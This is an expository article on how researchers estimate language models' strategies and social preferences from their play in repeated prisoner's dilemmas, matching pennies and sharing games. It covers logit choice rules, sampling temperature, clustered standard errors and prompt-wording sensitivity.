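# Estimating the strategies and social preferences of language models from their play in games

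## The games, the models and the quantities to be estimated

Experimental economists study people's strategies, and how much people care about one another, by having them play simple games for money. A subject who gives a stranger half of ten dollars, or who keeps cooperating with a partner who has just cheated, gives up money, and the amount is evidence about what the subject values. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, play the same games, and have fitted the same kinds of statistical models to their choices. They estimate quantities such as the share of play that matches each of several known strategies, or the weight on another player's payoff implied by a language model's choices.

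Language models are unusual experimental subjects. The experimenter partly controls how random their answers are. A model can answer the same question ten thousand times if someone pays for the computing, but a small change in wording can change its answer, and the company that runs it may alter or withdraw it during a study.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the work on strategies uses one game, in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more in that round whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer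 tournaments around 1980, and several language-model studies have kept them. The payoffs also meet what Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments on people, describe as a common requirement, that steady cooperation earns each player more over two rounds (6 points) than taking turns exploiting each other (5 points).

Repeating a game changes the players' incentives. In the usual laboratory design, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. The players know δ but not when the game will end. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so a game with δ = 0.75 lasts four rounds on average. Some papers instead report the stopping probability, 1 − δ, which is easy to mistake for δ.

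If the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more; at δ = 0.75 the totals are 12 and 8. A player who cares only about points therefore has good reason to cooperate, provided she expects this sort of opponent. If she thinks the other player might always defect instead, then at δ = 0.75 starting with cooperation is worth the risk when she puts the chance of the reciprocating opponent at one in five or more. Such doubt seems to matter a good deal to people. Pooling data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only in games where a little confidence in the other player is enough to make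 cooperation worthwhile.

When players know that a game has ten rounds, a player who wants only points does best to defect in round ten. The textbook argument is that the same then holds for round nine, and so on back to round one.

### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probability of each move, after every possible history of the game. There are infinitely many strategies, so researchers often study only memory-one strategies, which depend on just the previous round. Five cooperation probabilities completely describe such a strategy. The table follows the list in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). In each pair of letters, the player's own last move comes first.

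| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD (defects in every round) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLC (cooperates in every round) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous TFT | 1 | 1 | small | 1 | small |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

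TFT copies the other player's last move. GRIM is the unforgiving rule from the calculation above. WSLS repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1, so it cooperates after mutual defection.

Several of these strategies are nearly the same. TFT and GRIM differ only in the entry for the round after a player has defected against a cooperator. GRIM and WSLS differ only after mutual defection. If play never reaches the history where two strategies differ, no amount of data can distinguish them. Two cooperative players may never reach it.

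Each entry can be any probability from 0 to 1. Pal and colleagues put each of the five situations to OpenAI's GPT-5 fifty times, and the fractions of cooperative answers gave the vector (1; 1, 0, 0.54, 1), about halfway between WSLS and Forgiver. Some sensible rules can't be described with five numbers. "Defect only if the other player has defected twice in a row" requires two rounds of memory, and a full memory-two strategy has 21 probabilities.

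### Games about sharing

Four other games recur, mostly in work on concern for others.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between herself and a second player, who must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the split, in which case both get nothing. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may reflect kindness or just fear of refusal, a motive that is absent in the dictator game.

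In the trust game, the first player sends some of her money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns the most by keeping her own money and still taking her share of the pot.

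### Why a cooperation rate is not enough

Researchers use such play to estimate a strategy and a set of social-preference parameters. The parameters are numbers in a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the player wants them. They measure how much a player values others' payoffs or dislikes unequal ones. To estimate either a strategy or these parameters, researchers fix a family of rules in advance and choose the rule that best fits the observed choices. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a narrow family yields numbers that are easy to interpret, but it rules out some behaviour from the start and fits badly if the subject behaves that way.

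It would be simpler to report how often a model cooperates, and many studies do. But take a cooperation rate of 60 per cent over ten rounds. Here are some ways to get it:

| Strategy | The other player's moves | The player's own moves |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | CCCCCDDDDD | CCCCCCDDDD |
| GRIM | CCCCCDDDDD | CCCCCCDDDD |
| WSLS | CCDDDDDDDD | CCCDCDCDCD |
| Cooperate with probability 0.6, whatever happened | Any | Six Cs on average |

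Pooling six subjects who always cooperate with four who never do also gives a cooperation rate of 60 per cent. These players would behave very differently against a new opponent. The TFT and GRIM players have identical records, move for move. Their records would differ only if the other player returned to cooperation, because TFT would cooperate one round later and GRIM would keep defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette make the same point about a pair who cooperate in every round, since ALLC and GRIM would both produce that record.

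A player's motive may remain unclear even when her strategy is known. Suppose she values each of the other player's points at *a* times one of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *a* is above 2/3. Against a defector, she cooperates if *a* is above 1/4. A player with *a* = 0.7 will therefore cooperate in every round of any game with these payoffs. A perfectly selfish player who faces GRIM at δ = 0.75 will also cooperate in every round, for the reasons given earlier. A player who simply dislikes unequal payoffs may cooperate for as long as she expects the other to.

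Changing the game can distinguish these motives. If the match lasts only one round, the selfish player defects, while the player with *a* = 0.7 still cooperates. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a 2005 experiment in which people cooperated four times as often at δ = 0.75 as in one-round games. Kindness alone would not produce that difference, so people's cooperation is at least partly strategic.

### From utility to probability: the logit choice rule

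Neither people nor language models choose the same option every time, so the estimator needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the logit choice rule:

P(option *i*) = exp(λ*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ*u*ⱼ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the utility of option *i*, the sum runs over all the options, and λ is the choice precision. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, the better one is chosen 73 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 95 per cent at λ = 3.

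*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study that applies the rule to language models, traces the formula to several independent precedents, including Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom about choice, Daniel McFadden's 1974 derivation, and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. Economists usually have McFadden's version in mind, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logit formula.

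The rule makes estimation possible but introduces a new ambiguity. A 60 per cent choice probability fixes only the product of λ and the utility gap, at about 0.405. In a single round against a sure cooperator, the gap in favour of cooperating is 3*a* − 2, so 60 per cent cooperation fits *a* = 0.80 with λ = 1 and *a* = 0.68 with λ = 10 equally well. The first pair of values describes a fairly generous player who chooses noisily, and the second describes a less generous player who is nearly indifferent but responds strongly to small differences in utility.

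A different game will distinguish the noisy player from the sharp one, but more data from the same game will not. If the defector's payoff rises from 5 to 6, the noisy player should still cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, while the sharp one should almost never cooperate. Studies of social preferences use many payoff tables for this reason.

Comparing values of λ across studies can be misleading. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* cites an argument by the economist Nathaniel Wilcox that precision is not comparable between contexts unless the researcher puts utility on a common scale. In the simplest case, multiplying every payoff by 100 divides the estimated λ by 100 if behaviour stays the same.

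### How a language model makes a choice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software divides the logits by the temperature, τ, and converts the results into probabilities. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

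In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these scores fixed, the top token has a probability of 0.87 at τ = 0.5, 0.64 at τ = 1 and 0.45 at τ = 2. At τ = 0 the formula would require division by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token instead.

In a game experiment, the experimenter gives the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and the results of any earlier rounds, and the model chooses a move. Pal and colleagues call the two moves L and R, to avoid words like "cooperate", and ask for the letter alone. Suppose L is the cooperative move, and a model scores it 0.405 higher than R and gives every other token a negligible probability. The model will cooperate 60 per cent of the time at temperature τ = 1, 69 per cent at τ = 0.5, and always at τ = 0. The cooperation rate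 therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter sets.

The sampling formula has the same form as the logit choice rule, with 1/τ in place of λ. (Economists use "logit" for the rule that gives choice probabilities, while in machine learning it means the scores that go into the rule.) Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the match is exact, with the scores as utilities and τ setting the size of the random shock. But λ need not equal 1/τ, because λ measures how sharply choices respond to *payoffs*. A model whose scores hardly move when the payoffs change will have a low λ at any ordinary temperature. The scores also depend on things unrelated to payoffs. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the list could change its score.

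Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes intermediate text before it gives its choice. It draws each token of the reasoning in the same way, based on the text so far. Much of the randomness can then enter early, in how the reasoning starts, and the final letter may be close to certain by the time the model reaches it.

Reasoning text can also show, or at least suggest, why a model cooperates. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, quote a passage that Google's Gemini wrote before its first move in a game with the payoffs used here and a 75 per cent chance of *ending* after each round. Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds, which would be correct for a 75 per cent chance of continuing, and argued for opening with cooperation, as in tit-for-tat. The correct expected length is 1.33 rounds. At δ = 0.25, a selfish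 player has no reason to cooperate even against an opponent who plays GRIM, because cooperating throughout earns 4 points on average and defecting earns 5.33. Someone who saw only the move might attribute it to concern for the other player, but the arithmetic error explains it at least as well.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives the rules of a game, it may answer, or it may write more rules, because many documents continue that way. Post-training then adjusts the model using demonstrations of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for success at tasks. The post-trained model follows instructions and answers questions consistently. Nearly all the models that the public uses are post-trained.

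A post-trained model's generosity could come from the human writing it first learned from or from the developer's later choices, and its play alone is not enough to tell which.

### Where the practice came from and what it is for

In a 2023 paper, the economist John Horton proposed that language models could serve as simulated subjects. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), argues that the models have absorbed so much human writing about bargaining, prices and fairness that they work as rough computational models of people. Its tests include dictator games, each consisting of a single decision.

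Studies of repeated play followed within months. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three generations of OpenAI's GPT models play ten-round games against each other and against simple scripted players, at temperature 0 and with one-token answers. GPT-4 did not return to cooperation after an opponent defected even once. Later studies, including *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025), used longer matches and compared the results with human play. For most of their work, Pal and colleagues asked models directly what they would do after each possible outcome instead of having them play matches.

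People want these estimates for different purposes, and an estimate that serves one may be useless for another.

One purpose is to predict what an AI agent will do when it acts for someone. Buchanan and Foster point out that a person who delegates a decision cannot specify her preferences for every case, so the model acts on its own defaults in the other cases. For this purpose, the estimate has to come from the agent as people will use it, with the same instructions, temperature and reasoning mode. It also has to cover histories of play that rarely occur, because the agent will eventually meet an opponent that the experimenter did not anticipate.

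Comparing models requires less realism and more control. If two models each play against a third that adapts to them, a difference in their cooperation rates may come from the third model's behavior. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) addresses this by including matches against 13 scripted strategies, such as TFT and GRIM, so that every model faces opponents that follow the same rules. The comparison may then be valid even if the models would cooperate at different rates in a real negotiation.

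The most demanding use is Horton's original one, in which models stand in for human subjects and the researcher needs the spread of behaviour across people as well as the average. Strategy frequency estimation (SFEM) is a statistical method that estimates what share of subjects follows each strategy on a list. In one human experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, at δ = 0.75, SFEM estimated that 40 per cent of subjects played TFT, 30 per cent ALLD and 21 per cent GRIM, while the rest played a version of TFT that opens with a defection. A single model with a single set of five probabilities could match that group's cooperation rate exactly without reproducing the subjects who always defect. Horton and colleagues get variety by telling the model to be different people, but these invented people may not differ in the way real ones do.

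## Deciding what counts as one subject

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same prompt 1,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model cooperates in 600 replies. The textbook formula for a proportion gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 63 per cent. Whether that interval is right depends on what the researcher thinks the 1,000 replies represent.

Treating 1,000 replies as 1,000 subjects gives a confidence interval for a population that doesn't exist, because every reply came from the same weights and the same prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses nearly the same case, 1,000 completions treated as 1,000 participants, to illustrate confidence intervals that are too narrow.

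The 1,000 replies could instead come from one subject observed 1,000 times. For a fixed model, prompt and settings, replies in fresh conversations are independent draws, like tosses of one bent coin, so 57 to 63 per cent is a sound interval for how often this model cooperates when given this prompt. The interval does not apply to a reworded prompt. Milička (2024) points out in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that repeating a prompt only samples the same distribution again. A researcher who varies the prompts can generalise to other prompts chosen in a similar way, but only for the same model and settings.

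Or the replies could be draws from a simulated population, so that 60 per cent estimates the share of some group of people who would cooperate. Horton uses the models this way, usually describing a different person in each prompt. Researchers can apply the estimate to real people only after checking it against them, and a simulation that passes this check on one task can fail it on another. Lin cites a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues in which simulated people reproduced human play in the ultimatum game but not the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's guesses to average out near the truth, which depends on their errors being independent.

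Most work on strategies treats the model as one subject, and problems then arise from the prompts. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, a single reply, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit is the wording in a study of prompt wording and the model in a comparison of models. Counting replies as if they were experimental units is called pseudoreplication.

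### How much 480 replies are worth

The cost of pseudoreplication depends on how similar the replies within a cluster are. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If every prompt variant has the same cooperation rate, ρ is 0. If each variant always gets the same answer, but the answer differs from one variant to another, ρ is 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Leslie Kish published in 1965 for clustered surveys:

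design effect = 1 + (*B* − 1)ρ

Here *B* is the number of replies per cluster. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent replies that would be equally informative.

If a researcher collects 40 replies to each of 12 prompt variants and the correlation within variants is ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 480 replies give as much information as about 23 independent ones. The correlation would be about this high if the model cooperated 85 per cent of the time in six variants and 15 per cent in the other six. At ρ = 1, the 480 replies give as much information as 12 independent ones. The margin of error around a pooled share of one half is 4.5 percentage points if the researcher ignores the clustering, about 20 points at ρ = 0.5, and 28 at ρ = 1.

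More replies per variant barely help, but more variants do:

| Variants | Replies per variant | Total replies | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 23 |
| 12 | 400 | 4,800 | 24 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 87 |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 480 |

Repeating a prompt, however many times, never gives more information than 1/ρ independent replies would, where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this correlation for models that rated the same item ten times. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made the ten ratings equivalent to between 1.81 and 1.07 independent ones.

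Replies to the same prompt are often less correlated when the prompts ask about many different things, but the effective sample size is still much smaller than the number of replies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 across 120 prompts with 20 replies each, so its 2,400 replies had an effective size of 407. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.171 and an effective size of about 1,716 for 8,830 replies. Its original analysis treated all the replies as independent, and the paper reports that its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

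All this assumes that the researcher wants to know how the model plays the game in general and treats the 12 variants as a sample of possible wordings. If she cares only about those 12 wordings, which is rare, the differences between them are no longer a source of error, and the margin on their average falls to about 3 points.

### Foster's matching pennies experiment

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found correlations close to 1 in a game where the replies should have been random.

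In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions. The Row player wants the choices to match and the Column player wants them to differ. Foster used an asymmetric version from a 2001 paper by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. The table gives Row's payoff and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
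| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

A predictable player loses to an observant opponent, so in equilibrium both players randomise, each with the probabilities that leave the *other* player indifferent. Column is indifferent only if Row plays Top half the time, whatever *k* is. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row is indifferent when *kq* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 2(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/*k*. Raising Row's prize for Top should therefore leave Row's play unchanged and make Column play Left less often. But at *k* = 8, 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's subjects in the Row position chose Top, rather than the predicted half.

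Foster set *k* to 2, 4 and 8 and the base prize to $10, $100 and $1,000 (no money changed hands). Three of the six models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) have public weights, so Foster could run them locally. The other three (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) were commercial. Foster labeled the actions with three different pairs of letters, swapped the letters within each pair, and listed the actions in both orders, for a total of 12 counterbalanced variants. For each variant of each decision, Foster collected 40 valid replies from each open-weight model and 10 from each commercial one, each in a fresh conversation.

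When playing as Row with reasoning on, all six models responded to their own prize, much as people do. The share choosing Top rose by 0.33 to 0.36 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of *k*, whereas in equilibrium it would not change. At *k* = 8, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. Some of the similarity to people may come from recall, at least for Gemini, which named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning summaries for 42 per cent of its Row replies at *k* = 4 and a $100 prize.

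The models varied more as Column. In equilibrium, Column plays Left 25 per cent of the time at *k* = 4 and 12.5 per cent at *k* = 8. Haiku came closest, with 19.4 and 16.7 per cent, and Gemini never chose Left at either value. Nemotron chose whichever action was listed first in 95.5 per cent of its Column replies. Each action was listed first in half the variants, so Nemotron chose Left close to half the time (47 per cent at both values), much like a player who ignores the payoffs and tosses a coin.

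The same thing happened to every model at *k* = 2, where the game is symmetric and the payoffs favour neither action. As Row, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. The pooled shares were almost exactly one half because Foster had counterbalanced the order, but replies within a single variant hardly varied. Replies were similarly uniform where the payoffs did favour an action. At *k* = 4 and 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of its 72 Row prompts.

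Here are three pooled shares near one half, all at the $100 prize. The last two columns come from applying the formulas above to Foster's results for each variant.

| Case | Pooled share | Shares in the separate variants | Correlation within variants | Worth of 480 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no reasoning, Top at *k* = 4 | 50.0% | 100% in the six that list Top first, 0% in the other six | 1 | 12 |
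| Nemotron, reasoning, Left at *k* = 4 | 47.7% | 85–100% if Left is first, 0–7.5% if second | about 0.8 | about 15 |
| Nemotron, no reasoning, Left at *k* = 8 | 49.6% | 7.5% to 80%, mostly depending on the letter | about 0.15 | about 70 |

A valid significance test can still be misleading here. Over all three prizes, Gemma 4 without reasoning chose Top in 55.8 per cent of 1,440 replies at *k* = 4, and Foster's exact binomial test rejects one half at *p* < 0.001. This result rules out fair coin-tossing, since fair tosses would be independent, but it does not show that Gemma 4 leans towards Top. The replies came from only 36 distinct prompts (12 variants at three prizes), and most prompts got the same answer nearly every time. If each prompt counts as about one observation, the standard error is about 8 points, and 55.8 per cent is less than one standard error from a half.

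Foster read 68 of the reasoning texts to check whether the models don't randomise because they are failing to work out that they should. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the models calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be tossing a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

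In a second task, which involved no game, the models had to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning on and unequal probabilities, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time, even when the stated split was two thirds to one third. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. The models made a different error when shown their own earlier choices. Asked for an even split over ten decisions, five of the six switched letters 80 to 99 per cent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent tosses would produce about 12 such sequences.

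Foster also offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the stated-probability task they nearly always used it, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomising would produce in samples of that size. In the game, use of the tool varied. Haiku used it in almost every decision, and its response to its own prize almost disappeared. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions at *k* = 2 but only 7 per cent at the higher values, and kept choosing Top.

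So an intermediate share from a model without a randomiser may reflect real randomness in its replies, as with Nemotron's answers without reasoning, but it is at least as likely to come from mixing near-certain answers to different prompts.

### Standard errors for a dozen variants and a handful of models

The simplest remedy is to average the replies within each variant and treat the 12 averages as the data. Lin notes that this is mathematically equivalent to fitting a multilevel model when the clusters are of equal size. In the earlier example, with six variants near 85 per cent and six near 15, averaging gives a margin of error of about 23 points. In a regression, the corresponding step is to cluster the standard errors by variant, which allows for any pattern of correlation among replies to the same variant.

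Twelve clusters are few, however. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reviews evidence that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and Lin considers fewer than roughly 20 risky. Foster therefore used a wild cluster bootstrap. To test whether a slope is zero, the researcher fits the regression with the slope fixed at zero and keeps the residuals. She then draws one random weight for each variant, multiplies all of that variant's residuals by it, uses the results to build an artificial data set and re-estimates the slope. After several thousand repetitions, she counts how often the artificial test statistic is as large as the real one. Because one weight applies to all 40 replies in a variant, the artificial data preserve the correlation among them. With 12 variants, the common weights of +1 and −1 allow only 4,096 combinations, so Foster drew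 from six possible weights, which allow about two billion.

The bootstrap can't make up for variants the researcher never wrote. If all 12 variants share a feature that matters, such as calling the other player "another participant", resampling won't reveal its effect. Some researchers also disagree about the best method for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on clustered test questions and found that only those from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

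When two models are compared on the same prompts, a variant that raises cooperation in both adds nothing to the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* explains that widening the interval by the design effect would therefore be a correction in the wrong direction. Its test shuffles the outcomes among the replies to each prompt and checks how often this produces a gap between the models as large as the real one.

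That test can show that two particular models differ on those prompts, but it doesn't support claims about language models in general, because the sample for such claims is the set of models tested. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models. Even a larger set may be less varied than it seems, because developers train on similar text and sometimes on the output of one another's models. When five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a variance of 1.17 in the number of yes votes, against 0.38 for independent voters. By the same arithmetic, the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters. This overstates their dependence, since models also agree when they are right. The safest course is to estimate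 each model separately, as Foster did with the slopes.

### What a mixture share means for a single model

These problems are more serious when the estimate is a set of strategy shares from SFEM. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applied SFEM to people who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI, and estimated a GRIM share of 55.6 per cent among those who could exchange messages only before play. This naturally suggests that a little over half of those people used GRIM.

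SFEM is designed to estimate the share of a population that uses each strategy, but a single model is not a population. Fontana and colleagues ran SFEM on each of a model's game histories and averaged the scores, which need not add up to 1 across strategies. Those scores are better understood as how closely the model's play resembles each strategy than as shares.

Suppose a researcher pools the games of one model and estimates 60 per cent TFT and 40 per cent GRIM. Since TFT and GRIM differ only in whether the player returns to cooperation after defecting against a cooperator, the estimate amounts to a finding that the model did so about 60 per cent of the time. At least three kinds of behaviour would produce it:

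- **Prompt-driven modes.** Some variants always lead to TFT and others always lead to GRIM. The 60 per cent then depends on which variants the researcher happened to write. If the order of the options decides the mode, counterbalancing will force the split to 50:50.
- **A draw in each game.** Under any one prompt, the model plays TFT in 60 per cent of games and GRIM in the rest, and keeps to the same strategy throughout a game.
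- **One stochastic strategy.** The model returns to cooperation with probability 0.6 at every opportunity, whatever it did before. Its memory-one vector is (1; 1, 0, 0.6, 0), which is on neither line of the list.

Researchers have long studied the last possibility in people. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2018), in *God Does Not Play Dice, but Do We?*, reanalysed 145,000 decisions and concluded that people play "semi-grim" strategies, in which they cooperate with some intermediate probability after exactly one player has defected. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let subjects specify probabilities directly. Most subjects used mixed strategies, although they moved towards TFT, GRIM and ALLD over time.

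A researcher can distinguish the three kinds of behaviour by having the model play a scripted opponent that defects in rounds 3 and 8 and cooperates in all the others. Under any of the three, the model cooperates at first and then defects in rounds 4 and 9 while the opponent cooperates. Its moves in rounds 5 and 10 therefore both test whether it returns to cooperation. The researcher runs many games with each prompt variant and calculates how strongly the moves in those two rounds correlate.

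| What produces the 60:40 split | Correlation between the two tests in one game | Correlation between games with the same variant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-driven modes | 1 | 1 |
| A draw in each game | 1 | 0 |
| One stochastic strategy | 0 | 0 |

Implementation errors lower the correlations of 1, to about 0.8 if the model departs from its strategy 5 per cent of the time. Real models may also combine the three sources of variation. A correlation of 0.7 within games and 0.3 between games of the same variant would mean that the prompt accounts for 30 per cent of the variance, something particular to the game for 40 per cent, and fresh randomness for the remaining 30 per cent.

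The within-game part of the test is easy. If the model draws afresh each time, its two answers agree in 52 per cent of games, and the chance that they agree in all 20 games is about two in a million. The comparison between variants is harder because it depends on the number of variants. For this, Foster's chi-square test checks whether all 12 variants could share one choice probability.

A high correlation within games can have more than one cause. A language model carries nothing from one round to the next except the text in its context. If that text contains only the moves, every game with a given variant looks identical up to round 5, because TFT and GRIM have prescribed the same moves until then. The model can't be remembering an earlier choice between them, so it must choose in round 5 and then repeat itself in round 10 because it sees its earlier move. If its earlier reasoning stays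 in the context, though, the model can write in round 1 that it will play tit-for-tat and follow that plan for the whole game. Whether the reasoning stays depends on easily overlooked software settings. Foster reports that Qwen3.8's chat template keeps earlier reasoning by default, while those of Gemma 4 and Nemotron delete it. A negative correlation is also possible, since the models alternated so regularly when they saw their past choices, and it would suggest a strategy with more than one round of memory.

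Pal and colleagues asked GPT-5 about each situation separately, which can't show whether a model's choices within a game are linked. They found that after defecting against a cooperator, GPT-5 returned to cooperation with probability 0.54. They could have got that figure whether GPT-5 would choose afresh each time the situation arose or choose once and keep to that choice for the rest of the game.

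The difference matters to anyone who plays against the model, for example when an opponent defects once by accident and then always cooperates. If the model has one stochastic strategy, it returns to cooperating after 1.7 rounds on average, and fewer than one game in a hundred takes more than six. If it draws a strategy for each game, 40 per cent of games never return to cooperation. If the prompt determines the strategy, recovery depends entirely on the prompt, and no game returns to cooperation when the prompt leads to GRIM.

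## Writing the prompts and collecting valid choices

If wording alone can decide whether a model ever returns to cooperation, researchers need to know which features of the wording matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the layout of a persona prompt, the description of the game, and the record of past rounds. Four models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, either against a copy of themselves or against one of four scripted opponents (tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect, and random). Each condition had 30 matches.

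The persona prompt told the model that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, intending the content to stay the same. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that corrects for multiple comparisons, gives the rates as 98.2 per cent with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. For each feature of the prompt, the accompanying table shows the follow-up's largest gap in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when copies of a model played each other.

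| Feature | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona layout | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

Each layout had only one text, so the 30 matches show that these particular texts led to different levels of cooperation, not that bullet lists reduce cooperation in general. The gap also depends on the opponent. GPT-5.2's gap between paragraph and list averaged 27 points against the scripted players and 75 against itself, probably because two copies react to each other's defections. Scripted opponents are therefore better for measuring how wording affects a model's own strategy.

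A model's choices can reasonably change with the prompt. For example, one description of the game called the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", which arguably makes it a different situation. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers decide in advance which changes should matter for their claim. If a relevant change alters the result, the claim holds only under some conditions. If an irrelevant change alters it, such as a change in layout, the result depends on the implementation.

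Newer models may be less sensitive to how a choice is presented, at least when they can calculate an answer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 game tokens, and recorded the sure amount at which each model switched. Reversing the options, changing the answer format or showing all the amounts together moved this amount by less than 0.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by 0.4 to 1.5 for Claude Opus 5. The first three models seem to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such formula, so their choices may not be as stable there.

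### Choices to make in the prompt

A prompt can give the payoffs in sentences or in a matrix. Foster used one sentence per outcome, stating what both players earn. A matrix is shorter, but the model must work out which number in each cell is its own payoff, and the layout looks more like a textbook. But with sentences, the order in which the outcomes are listed may also affect the model's choices.

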